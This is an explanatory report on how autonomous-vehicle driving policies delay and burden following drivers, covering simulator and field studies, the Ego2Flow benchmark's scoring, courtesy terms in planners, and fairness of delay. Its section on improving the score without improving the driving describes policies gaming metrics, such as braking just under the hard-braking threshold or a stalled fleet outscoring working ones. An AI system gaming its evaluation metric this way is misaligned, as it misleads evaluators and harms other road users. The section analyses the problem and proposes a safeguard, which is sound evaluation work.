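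Those groups did differ in average clearance, which was 24.6 m behind the scripted car and 46.1 m behind the human-modelled one. But participants behind the scripted car accelerated at about 1.25 m/s² after each stop, more than twice the car's own rate, so they quickly caught up with it. A standard car-following model would predict much the same. The braking patterns are more useful for comparing policies. Participants slowed gradually when the scripted car braked at 1 m/s², but braked late when it braked at any of the three higher rates.

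### Younger and older drivers

An average across drivers can hide opposite reactions. In Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues' *Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation* (2020), 36 people drove behind autonomous and human-driven cars in a simulator. Those younger than 34.5 left 18% less headway behind the autonomous cars than behind the human-driven ones, while older drivers left 2% more. Trust may explain the difference, since younger people consistently express more trust in autonomous vehicles in surveys the paper cites. However, each group was small, and 34.5 is an unusual age cutoff.

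The researchers then put these headways into a traffic simulation and ran 36 scenarios with different shares of autonomous vehicles. Average travel time rose by at most 2.3% and flow fell by at most 1.3%. This slowdown is surprising, because closer following by itself makes room for more vehicles. Its size is more informative than its direction, since even an 18% change in headway among younger drivers added at most 14 s to a ten-minute trip.

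Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, also combined the two methods, with 160 people in the driving simulator. In their traffic simulation, human drivers' headways, acceleration and deceleration all fell as the share of automated vehicles rose from zero to 75%. But the paper describes only one set of settings for the simulated humans. If those settings stayed the same throughout, the changes came from the surrounding traffic rather than from a new attitude to automation.

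They also summarise two experiments in which people drove among growing numbers of automated vehicles. The automated vehicles kept headways of at least 2.75 s in one experiment and at least 0.5 s in the other. Participants shortened their own headways in both, so they weren't simply copying the cars around them.

The effect may also depend on what the lead vehicle is doing. *Driving simulator study for the effects of autonomous vehicles on drivers behaviour* found that people drove less safely behind a conventional car than behind an autonomous one when the lead vehicle held a constant speed, but most safely behind the conventional car when it braked.

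### A mock self-driving car in Maryland

In June 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published an experiment designed to separate a car's appearance from its driving. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, used a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had large "self-driving" lettering, a roof pod and an illuminated rear sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

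The same researcher drove every trip. In the automated style, Super Cruise was on, the car kept strictly to the speed limit and the driver's hands were out of sight. In the manual style, the driver's hands were visible and the speed varied, reaching up to 5 mph over the limit. The team made eight trips for each of the six combinations, on Maryland highways in 2019, in daylight and outside rush hour. A radar tracked the vehicles behind, and an observer in the back seat watched the drivers who passed.

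| What the researchers measured | Ordinary appearance | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to pass the car | 4.4 to 4.6 s | 5.5 to 6.0 s |
| Passing drivers who looked at it for over 2 s | 3% | 30% |
| Drivers beside it who moved a lane further away | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Followers who tailgated | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Vehicles entering the lane ahead that cut in closely | 11.8% | 13.5% |

Only the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. Tailgating meant staying less than 1 s behind for at least 20 s, and a close cut-in left a gap of less than 0.6 s. The signs also drew surprised looks from 137 drivers, compared with one when the car looked ordinary. In 28 passing vehicles, someone appeared to photograph or film the car.

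The tailgating result matters most for the drivers behind. With 2,123 following vehicles, the 95% interval for the signs' effect on tailgating runs from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 4. That range is hard to reconcile with headways generally dropping by a whole second. Typical highway time gaps in the Waymo recordings were a little under 2 s, so such a drop would have put many more drivers within 1 s of the Cadillac.

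Drivers tailgated less when the sign read "Automation ON" (10.2%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (14.1%). Jenness and colleagues take this as evidence that people responded to the sign's meaning and not just to the car's odd appearance. But the "ON" rate is close to the 11.1% for the unmarked car, so the "OFF" rate was the unusual one. The difference (p = 0.022) is also weaker evidence because it comes from one of about thirty tests, and one or two of those would probably pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

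The car's driving style had no detectable effect on tailgating. Drivers took slightly longer to pass the car when it drove in the manual style, probably because it was going faster. They moved into and out of the lane beside it more often when it drove in the automated style.

The slower passing is itself a small externality. A driver who takes a quarter longer to pass has about a fifth less speed advantage. For example, someone who would have passed 5 m/s faster than the Cadillac passes only 4 m/s faster, and so loses about 6 m over 6 s, or 0.2 s at highway speed. Anyone close behind that driver in the passing lane loses the same time, although the autonomous vehicle didn't directly hold up either of them.

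The observer knew which signs were on display, which could have biased the counts of glances and expressions, but not the radar data. The researchers changed the signs in blocks rather than at random, though they collected half of the ordinary-looking trips before the marked ones and half after. The study's date is a bigger limitation, because few Maryland drivers had seen a self-driving car in 2019, whereas many people in San Francisco now share the road with one every day. Familiarity may have stopped drivers from staring, but it could also have made them bolder.

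### Burden that drivers feel

A driver may watch a hesitant car for several seconds, unsure what it will do, without losing time or braking. Delay and braking metrics would not capture any burden the driver felt.

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) propose a framework that covers this kind of burden in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. It has four parts: how the encounter affects the driver, including trust and perceived safety; whether the driver finds the vehicle's behaviour understandable and socially appropriate; how much effort the encounter takes; and how well the vehicle performs the manoeuvre. They recommend choosing measures from each part to suit the question rather than applying them all.

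They tried it on a motorway merge in virtual reality with 20 people, who took part in pairs. The researchers told participants that they would always meet each other, but in half of the trials the other car was under the control of a well-known algorithm that predicts how people will react. Each person drove 40 trials, and the team used one measure for each part of the framework:

| Part of the framework | Measure | Result with the algorithm |
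|---|---|---|
| Effect on the driver | Perceived safety, which drivers reported with buttons on the wheel | Drivers felt safe less often |
| Perception | Questionnaire after the drive | 13 of 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently |
| Effort | Time spent looking at the other car | Significantly longer |
| Ability | Collisions and who went first | 11 collisions against 3, not a significant difference; little change in who went first |

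Participants called the cars driven by the algorithm unpredictable, aggressive or reckless, although they didn't know a computer was driving them. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, seven became more cautious around these cars and five instead tried to get ahead of them, so a simulation with one typical follower would not reproduce both reactions.

Scarì and colleagues conclude that the algorithm would have scored about as well as a person on the usual performance measures. That is broadly right, but their measure of effort adds up all the time spent looking at the other car before the merge is complete, so a slower merge would raise the total even if the driver paid no more attention each second. The virtual cars also had no mirrors, and the questionnaire drew attention to the colours. The results apply to one algorithm, which the team had to retune for the simulator.

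An autonomous vehicle can also be less stressful to follow than a human-driven one. Wang and colleagues measured the electrical response of drivers' skin when the car ahead braked hard, and found stress levels 70% higher behind a human-driven car than behind an autonomous one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that autonomous vehicles are always more stressful to drive near, or infer stress from braking alone. Stress is best reported separately from delay, because there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

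Scarì and colleagues also doubt whether simulated drivers can replace real ones in such tests. Recorded cars cannot react, so there is no real interaction, and simple models such as the Intelligent Driver Model are known to misrepresent how people drive. This objection is decisive for measuring how burdened drivers feel, since a simulated driver feels nothing, but it matters much less for measuring delay.

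### Changing one headway in the gentle-braking example

Suppose that the first driver behind the gently braking vehicle is willing to follow it more closely, while the other three, who follow human drivers, drive as before. All four still enter the street 31 m apart. Only the first driver's time lag, $\tau$, changes from its original value of 1.6 s. For a headway $h$ at 15 m/s, the lag is $\tau = h - 7/15$.

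Cutting the headway by 18%, as the younger drivers did, shortens the distance this driver needs from 31 m to 25.4 m. The driver can use the spare 5.6 m to absorb part of the slowdown, losing 94.4 m instead of 100 m. The three drivers behind benefit equally. The table assumes that the first driver brakes at a steady rate and reaches 5 m/s as soon as the model requires. The last column uses the reference driver who delays each follower by 4 s.

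| First follower's headway | Lag $\tau$ | First follower's braking | Total delay against free flow | Total delay against the reference driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 s, as before | 1.60 s | 1.0 m/s² | 26.7 vehicle-seconds | 10.7 vehicle-seconds |
| 2% longer | 1.64 s | 1.0 m/s² | 26.8 vehicle-seconds | 10.8 vehicle-seconds |
| 18% shorter | 1.23 s | 1.1 m/s² | 25.2 vehicle-seconds | 9.2 vehicle-seconds |
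| 1 s shorter | 0.60 s | 1.4 m/s² | 22.7 vehicle-seconds | 6.7 vehicle-seconds |

The 18% change reduces total delay measured against free flow by only 6%. Followers cannot arrive before the vehicle they are stuck behind, so its driving largely determines their delay. If the first driver had already closed the gap before reaching the street, there would be no spare room and the total would be 26.7 vehicle-seconds in every row. The same saving is 14% of the delay measured against the reference driver, because that total is smaller.

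A driver who follows more closely also brakes harder, because they start braking later and have less time to slow down. Even in the last row, the braking stays below Jin's comfortable rate of 1.67 m/s².

The random variation in the extended Intelligent Driver Model can matter more than the headway. Suppose a driver is following at a steady speed and the simulator draws a new random acceleration every tenth of a second. With a $\sigma$ of 0.38 m/s², the driver decelerates harder than 0.5 m/s² about 9% of the time, nearly 6 s per minute, even though the leader never slows. With a $\sigma$ of 0.11 m/s², this almost never happens. An evaluator who used the larger value behind the reference driver and the smaller one behind the autonomous vehicle would wrongly credit the vehicle with preventing nearly 6 s of braking per minute, when the difference comes only from the random variation. Counting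 only decelerations harder than 3 m/s² removes the problem.

For ordinary streets, it is reasonable to use the usual headway for the main result and repeat the run with the first follower's headway 18% shorter. The Waymo recordings suggest that the true difference at 54 km/h is close to zero, and the Maryland experiment found no sign of a large difference at highway speeds. The row with a headway 1 s shorter would matter more if the Lyft and NGSIM recordings still differed when compared at the same speeds.

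## Comparing driving policies when the metrics disagree

Each of the three example policies ranks last on at least one metric, so an evaluator who uses only one metric largely determines the ranking by choosing it.

| Metric | Gentle braking | Sharp braking | Slow cruising | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay per follower, against free flow | 6.7 s | 4.2 s | 15 s | Slow cruising |
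| Total for four followers | 26.7 vehicle-seconds | 16.7 vehicle-seconds | 60 vehicle-seconds | Slow cruising |
| Delay index | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.25 | Slow cruising |
| Time each follower brakes harder than 0.5 m/s² | 10 s | 2.5 s | 3 s | Gentle braking |
| Peak braking | 1 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² | Sharp braking |
| Hard braking events, four followers | 0 | 4 | 0 | Sharp braking |

Gentle braking ties with slow cruising for the best result on peak braking and hard braking events, and comes second or last on every other metric. It may still be the most sensible choice, because it delays followers less than half as much as slow cruising and never makes them brake uncomfortably hard. It comes last on only one metric, and that result is less serious than the other policies' last places because ten seconds of braking at 1 m/s² is mild.

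To compare driving policies by calculation rather than judgement, an evaluator has to put seconds of delay and braking events on a common scale and decide how much each should count.

### Ego2Flow's eight scores

Ego2Flow, which Dong and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far. They built six maps for the driving simulator CARLA, based on real streets in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. They checked the maps by giving a driving model real camera images and matching simulated ones, then comparing the paths it planned. Over 5 s the paths differed by 0.80 m on average, 9.3% less than with the next-best method of building maps. This is good evidence that driving software responds to images of the simulated streets much as it does to real images, but it does not test whether the simulated traffic is realistic.

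Each city has eight test areas, which makes 48 scenarios. Four areas per city have a steady stream of trips, two have a temporary bottleneck such as a lane restriction, and two are for the disturbance test, in which a separately controlled lead vehicle brakes sharply. The policy under test drives either all the vehicles or the vehicles on about 30% of the trips, with BasicAgent, a simple CARLA controller, driving the rest.

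The throughput score is the share of trips that vehicles complete. For the other seven metrics, Dong and colleagues convert a measured value $x$ into a score between 0 and 1 with

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + x/c}$$

where $c$ is a fixed scale, the value at which the score falls to one half. The total is the plain average of the eight scores, multiplied by 100. Near misses in the table are the share of following time in which a vehicle would hit the one ahead within 1.5 s if neither changed speed.

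| Metric | Value that scores 0.5 | IDM-based | Traffic Manager | LEAD | UniAD | Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 60 s per trip | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Throughput | Half of trips completed | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Collisions | 1 per vehicle-km | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Near misses | 1% of following time | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
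| Hard braking | 5 per vehicle-km | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Speed variation | 2 m/s | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Peak speed-loss ratio | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Energy | 30 kWh per 100 vehicle-km | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| **Total** | | **71.8** | **64.6** | **54.2** | **49.2** | **37.5** |

The two policies on the left follow hand-written rules, one based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the other supplied with CARLA. LEAD, UniAD and Alpamayo are the learned policies. LEAD does well on Bench2Drive, which scores only the vehicle being tested, but here it did much worse than both rule-based controllers.

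Of the five policies, UniAD has the best score for speed variation but the second-worst score for delay, and its vehicles completed only a third of their trips. Its scores correspond to a speed variation of roughly 1.3 m/s and a mean delay of just over a minute, compared with 1.7 m/s and 20 s for the IDM-based controller. UniAD's traffic may have been smooth partly because it was slow, but slow traffic is not always smooth, since Alpamayo's vehicles completed about as few trips and had the worst speed variation.

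No people drove in these tests, and the following vehicles ran either BasicAgent or a copy of the policy under test. The delay scores, like the hard-braking scores, also include the tested vehicles, so they don't show how much a learned policy delays other drivers. Even Traffic Manager, which had the best collision score, must have averaged at least one collision every 12 km, far more than human drivers have on real streets. The tests are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in driving software than for predicting how it would affect a city's traffic.

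### What the weights decide

Even with equal weights, the scales contain strong value judgements. A delay of 0.6 s per trip lowers the delay score by as much as one collision every 100 vehicle-km lowers the collision score, because each is a hundredth of its scale. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off on a real road. Dong and colleagues chose the formula to keep extreme values from dominating the total, but this also means that extra delay barely counts once delays are long. Going from no delay to one minute lowers the delay score by half a point, while going from ten minutes to eleven lowers it by less than a hundredth of a point.

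The number of metrics in each category matters too. Three of the eight concern safety, two efficiency, two stability and one energy, so safety has three times the weight of energy. LEAD and UniAD show what happens when the weights change:

| Weighting | LEAD | UniAD |
|---|---|---|
| Eight metrics equally | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| Four categories equally | 51.9 | 47.5 |
| 60% on the two stability metrics, the rest equally | 44.3 | 46.0 |
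| Mean delay only | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Speed variation only | 50.8 | 61.1 |

If the other six metrics share the remaining weight equally, UniAD overtakes LEAD only when the two stability metrics, speed variation and the peak speed-loss ratio, make up about half of the total. The order of these two policies is therefore fairly robust, and so is the order of the top two. If one metric's weight is raised and the others share the rest equally, Traffic Manager moves ahead of the IDM-based controller only when collisions make up about two-thirds of the total, or energy about three-quarters. But someone who cares mainly about collisions might well choose such a weight, and Dong and colleagues suggest that developers look for trade-offs that suit their own priorities.

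For the followers in the worked examples, gentle braking has the best average score, 0.95, from 0.90 for delay and 1 for hard braking. Slow cruising averages 0.90 and sharp braking 0.88. Sharp braking would come first only if delay had more than about 84% of the weight, so gentle braking is a sound choice for almost anyone who cares about both metrics.

### Policies designed to spare other drivers

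An evaluator applies weights after the drive, but a developer can also build them into the driving policy so that the vehicle accounts for its negative effects on other people when choosing its actions.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, did this by adding a *courtesy term* to the cost that the car tries to minimise:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

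$C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, $C_H$ is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost that driver could have had in a comparison situation. The driver's cost combines safety, speed, comfort and progress, so it is not measured in seconds. The weight $\lambda$ sets how courteous the car is. Because the term can't go below zero, the car gets no credit for leaving someone better off. The researchers justify this with the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains.

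The experiments used three baselines for comparison: the autonomous car is absent, it does everything it can to help the human driver, or it carries on as before. The choice of baseline decided who went first when a person wanted to turn right in front of the approaching car. With either of the first two baselines, the courteous car slowed down and let the person go. With the third, it went first, because the person would have had to wait anyway.

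In simulated lane changes, a higher $\lambda$ made the car leave a larger gap, so the driver behind braked less. When that driver started out slightly faster, the courteous car moved in behind instead of cutting in front. When turning left, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver instead of forcing them to brake, as the selfish car did. Sun and colleagues also fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian freeway and tested them on another 53. The cost function with a courtesy term matched the drivers' behaviour more closely than the one without. This suggests that people are courteous, although a driver who leaves a large gap may also be trying to avoid being hit from behind.

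How courteous people are depends on where they drive. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) defined courtesy as changing the other driver's likely behaviour as little as possible. From recordings at roundabouts, they estimated that courtesy dominated the behaviour of entering drivers 49% of the time at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs. The last two figures come from 25 and 26 pairs of cars, so the national difference is uncertain. But a developer who wants a car to be "as courteous as a human" still has to specify which human drivers it should match. In the paper's simulations, courteous cars kept further from the other car than selfish ones did, yet their encounters were shorter on average (4.4 s instead of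 4.6 s).

### Social value orientation

Many later designs borrow *social value orientation* from psychology, where it describes how people divide rewards between themselves and others. It is an angle $\varphi$, and the vehicle maximises

$$R = \cos(\varphi)\,R_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\,R_{\text{others}}$$

At 0° the vehicle is selfish, at 45° it gives both sides equal weight, and at 90° it considers only others.

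*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) applied the idea to car-following. The automated vehicle was penalized for the squared difference between its follower's speed and the speed limit. In a simulation, raising the angle from 0° to 45° reduced the follower's average gap from 31.6 to 15.3 m and its headway from 2.17 to 1.08 s. With five recorded freeway drivers in front instead, average headway across the line of traffic fell by 4 to 8%.

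Ozkan and Ma count the shorter gaps as a benefit because they let the road carry more vehicles. The benefit to the follower is doubtful. That driver ended up about 20 m closer to the car in front of the autonomous vehicle, equivalent to 1.3 s of travel at 15 m/s, but had half as much room to react. A headway of 1.08 s is only just above the 1 s counted as tailgating in the Maryland experiment with the mock self-driving car.

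In Wang (2024), in *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving*, the vehicle weighs the same kind of penalty against its own acceleration, which stands in for energy use. A simulated autonomous vehicle followed a car with a speed profile recorded on a Minnesota highway, including two red lights, and three simulated human drivers followed the autonomous vehicle. The table gives changes relative to a nearly selfish setting:

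| Measure | Equal weights, whole drive | Altruistic, whole drive | Equal weights, 30 s around a red light | Altruistic, 30 s around a red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First follower's average speed | +0.5% | +6.5% | +62% | +87% |
| Third follower's average speed | +0.3% | +5.5% | +20% | +46% |
| Vehicle's own acceleration cost | +5% | +7% | +8% | +57% |

The equal-weights vehicle appears to help its followers a lot near the red light but makes almost no difference over the whole drive, probably because they approached the light faster and then had to wait for it anyway. The altruistic setting did save them time, with a modest increase in energy use, but these results come from one simulated drive with one recorded leader.

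Squaring the speed shortfall also distorts the comparison between policies. For a follower in the worked examples, the squared shortfall adds up to 667 m²/s under gentle braking and 675 m²/s under slow cruising. The penalty would be almost the same for both policies, although slow cruising delays the follower more than twice as much. The plain shortfall adds up to 100 m under gentle braking and 225 m under slow cruising, in proportion to the delay.

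### From courtesy to seconds of delay

Recent designs more often put the cost to others in units of time. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models partly altruistic vehicles at bottlenecks and defines the social cost of a strategy as the total delay that one more vehicle adds by adopting it. Psarou and colleagues train each routing vehicle to maximise

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i$$

where $e_i$ is its own travel time and $m_i$ the time it costs everyone else, from a counterfactual run without it. With $\beta = 1$, a second of someone else's time counts as much as a second of its own. That is easier to defend in public than a $\lambda$ or an angle.

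It is still unclear whether such vehicles have to sacrifice anything. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), the same kind of penalty helped both the autonomous vehicles and the whole system, but on the small test network, the best outcome for everyone was also the best for each vehicle. In Ingolstadt, a heavy penalty lengthened the autonomous vehicles' trips. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) explores whether vehicles trained with a simple reward can learn to behave in ways that benefit traffic as a whole. If they reliably can, a separate penalty may be unnecessary.

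Researchers still use social value orientation. *Learn2Drive* (2025) builds it into a neural network that controls a single vehicle to improve the flow of all the traffic around it.

Much current work leaves out the drivers behind the vehicle. *CaRL* (2025), which trains driving policies with simple rewards, penalises the vehicle for leaving its lane, speeding, coming close to a collision or giving an uncomfortable ride, but not for holding up the cars behind. A planner can also be called "socially aware" without being considerate. *MPCFormer* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that predicts how surrounding drivers will react to each possible manoeuvre. In a difficult simulated motorway exit, its collision rate was 0.5%, compared with 21.25% for a planner trained by trial and error. But all six terms in its cost function concern its own position, speed, comfort and steering,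 so it can gain by pulling out in front of a driver it predicts will brake, with no penalty for causing the braking.

### Slowing a group so that one car can merge

An autonomous car that is courteous to one driver can obstruct others. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the car was courteous to only one human driver. When $\lambda$ was high enough, it backed up to block a third vehicle so that this driver could pass undisturbed. They concede that this may not be practical on real roads.

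Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, studied a more realistic case, training four autonomous vehicles on a simulated motorway to make room for a car coming from a slip road. One vehicle slows down to open a gap, and the drivers behind it have to slow as well. The researchers raise the objection that this slows a large group to benefit one car.

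They reply that the group benefits overall. Human-driven and autonomous vehicles both travelled further on average than when the autonomous vehicles were selfish, and the slowdown shrank along the line of vehicles as drivers used up spare room. Cooperation among the autonomous vehicles was essential. The share of merges that failed fell from 74.4% when only one autonomous vehicle was altruistic to 12.2% when all were, and the average distance travelled rose from 269 m to 334 m.

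This answers the objection only for the simulator, where a car that fails to merge can't stop and hits a barrier at the end of the slip road. Much of the extra distance probably comes from avoiding those crashes. On a real slip road, a driver can often slow down and take a later gap, in which case the group slows down to save a few seconds rather than to prevent a collision. We also can't tell from an average whether the drivers who had to slow down gained anything.

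In an ordinary merge, whether letting a driver in reduces total delay depends on how many vehicles are behind. Suppose a driver at a side street would have to wait another 20 s to join the example street, and the autonomous vehicle lets them in by slowing gently to 10 m/s. Ignoring the road space the joining car takes up, each closely spaced follower loses 1.7 s. Four followers lose a total of 6.7 vehicle-seconds, well below the 20 s the waiting driver saves. With more than twelve, the followers lose more than the waiting driver gains. A policy of always letting drivers in, or of never doing so, will therefore sometimes cause more total delay than the alternative.

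### Should delay to followers count against a policy?

The argument for counting followers' delay is that they did not choose it and are not using the service that causes it. Neither the passenger nor the operator has much reason to reduce that delay unless someone measures it. A fleet also repeats the same driving behavior everywhere it operates. If 1,000 vehicles each imposed the 10.7 vehicle-seconds that gentle braking adds relative to the reference driver, ten times a day, other people would lose about 30 vehicle-hours daily. California already applies the same principle to human drivers by requiring slow ones to let a queue pass.

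The most serious objection is that some of this delay makes driving safer. A vehicle that slows for a pedestrian, as it should, also delays the drivers behind it. Comparing the policy with a reference driver who also gives way addresses much of this objection, because only the extra delay counts against the policy. Gentle and sharp braking both let the pedestrian cross, so it is fair to compare how much each delays followers and makes them brake.

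The reference driver doesn't help when the extra caution itself prevents injuries. Suppose that gentle braking prevents one serious injury in every ten million crossings, compared with the reference driver. No ordinary test would detect that benefit, but the added delay can be measured on the first run. Over ten million crossings with four followers each, the delay totals about 30,000 vehicle-hours. Someone has to decide whether preventing the injury is worth that much time, and many people would say it is. Reporting only the delay makes the extra caution seem to have no benefit. Evaluators should therefore always report delay alongside collision and near-miss rates, and warn readers when a test was too short to measure rare crashes.

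Pedestrians' time should also be counted, but adding it to drivers' delay isn't enough to choose a policy. If the autonomous vehicle and its four followers drove past without giving way, the pedestrian would wait a little over 8 s for the last of them. Giving way delays the followers by a total of 26.7 vehicle-seconds under gentle braking and 16.7 under sharp braking. Total delay would therefore be lower if the vehicles drove on, but few people would accept that at a pedestrian crossing. It is better to treat giving way as a requirement and use delay only to compare ways of doing it.

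Cautious vehicles could also change how people cross the road. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* describes a 2016 study in which Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse crossings. Someone who steps into the road today takes a small risk that the driver is distracted or drunk. If they know that a car will always stop, they can cross whenever they like. His model suggests that pedestrians would benefit and traffic would slow down. This prediction is theoretical and dates from when driverless cars were rare, but the policy choice it raises is still open. Planners could accept slower traffic and design streets around people on foot, or they could keep traffic moving by removing crossings and fencing off pavements, which would look like an improvement if delay were the only metric.

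Another objection is that a follower's wish to speed should carry no weight. Measuring delay from the speed limit, with the speed ratio capped at 1, meets this objection because driving at the limit then causes no measured delay. A vehicle that holds everyone to 12 m/s when 15 m/s is legal and safe still does. If frustrated drivers respond to a law-abiding vehicle with dangerous overtaking, that is a real harm, but it should be reported with the safety results rather than as delay.

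### One driver losing a minute or sixty losing a second

A total of 60 vehicle-seconds can mean that one driver lost a minute or that sixty drivers lost a second each. It is also what the four drivers behind the slow cruiser lose between them, at 15 s each. One way to express a preference among these cases is to raise each delay to a power before adding:

$$D_p = \sum_j d_j^{\,p}$$

With $p = 1$, all three cases score 60. With $p = 2$, the single driver scores 3,600, the slow cruiser's followers score 900 and the sixty drivers score 60. A policy that minimises this sum will therefore spread delay in small amounts over many people.

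There is a good argument for spreading delay across many drivers, since hardly anyone notices a second, while a minute can mean a missed train. But small delays add up when the same people bear them. A commuter who loses one second to each of sixty vehicles a day also loses a minute daily, and squaring each delay separately would treat that minute as almost harmless. Ignoring delays below some threshold has the same flaw, because a fleet could delay everyone by a second and be counted as causing no delay. Where researchers can follow the same drivers over time, they should add up each person's delay over a week or a month before judging how evenly delay is distributed.

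None of the designs above handles this well. Sun and colleagues' car accounts for one driver at a time, and they say courtesy to everyone at once remains an open problem. Psarou and colleagues' penalty adds up everyone's time with $p = 1$, so a long delay for one driver can be offset if enough others each save a second. For most purposes, reporting the total and the largest individual delay is enough, because readers can then judge the fairness themselves.

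### Improving the score without improving the driving

Once developers know which metric will be used to judge a policy, they have a reason to optimise that metric, and a policy trained by trial and error will do so even if nobody intended it to. A policy can reduce both delay and the time followers spend braking by braking late and hard, or it can avoid hard braking by cruising slowly.

Combining metrics makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a fourth policy brakes for the pedestrian at 2.9 m/s², just below the usual threshold for a hard braking event. Each follower loses 4.5 s, only slightly more than under sharp braking, and no hard braking events are counted. This policy averages 0.97 on Ego2Flow's scales for delay and hard braking, beating the three original policies because of where the threshold lies. Its followers still brake almost three times as hard as under gentle braking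 and well above the comfortable rate of 1.67 m/s².

Ego2Flow has several safeguards. Speeding can't offset delay, unfinished trips keep accumulating delay, and a run scores zero if the vehicles in ordinary traffic cover less than one metre in total. A fleet that moved a few metres and then stopped permanently would still pass that last check. It would complete no trips and score close to zero for delay and energy, but it would have no collisions, near misses or hard braking and almost no variation in speed. In the disturbance test, its followers would have no speed to lose. Under the published formulas, its total would be roughly 63 out of 100, higher than any of the three learned policies. Nobody has submitted such a fleet, and a reader would spot it at once from the throughput score. Setting a minimum throughput, below which a policy gets no total, would prevent such a fleet from being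 ranked above working policies.

### A minimum set of figures

A study that compares driving policies should publish at least the following, whatever composite score it also uses:

| Figure | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Total added delay in vehicle-seconds, against a named reference driver | Delay that any driver would have caused counts against the policy |
| The largest delay to one follower, and the 95th percentile | One driver losing a minute looks the same as sixty losing a second |
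| Unfinished trips, and the number and length of stalls | The worst cases drop out of the average |
| The range of followers' peak decelerations, as well as hard braking events | Braking just below the threshold looks harmless |
| The number of followers affected, and the peak speed-loss ratio | A slowdown that grows further back goes unnoticed |
| Collisions and near misses for all road users, and pedestrians' waiting time | Caution looks like waste |
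| The autonomous vehicle's own travel time | Nobody can tell whether its passenger gained what others lost |

The study also has to state the traffic density, the reference speed, where and when measurement stopped, and how much the results varied between runs. Compared with the reference driver who delays each follower by 4 s, sharp braking adds only 0.7 vehicle-seconds of delay in total, gentle braking adds 10.7, and slow cruising adds 44. All three totals would shrink if the followers were far enough apart, so the same policies could look almost equally harmless in a test on a quiet road.

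Developers should also disclose which of these figures they used in training. If a policy was trained to minimise delay, a low delay shows that the training worked, and the braking figures are a better test of how badly the policy affects the drivers behind.
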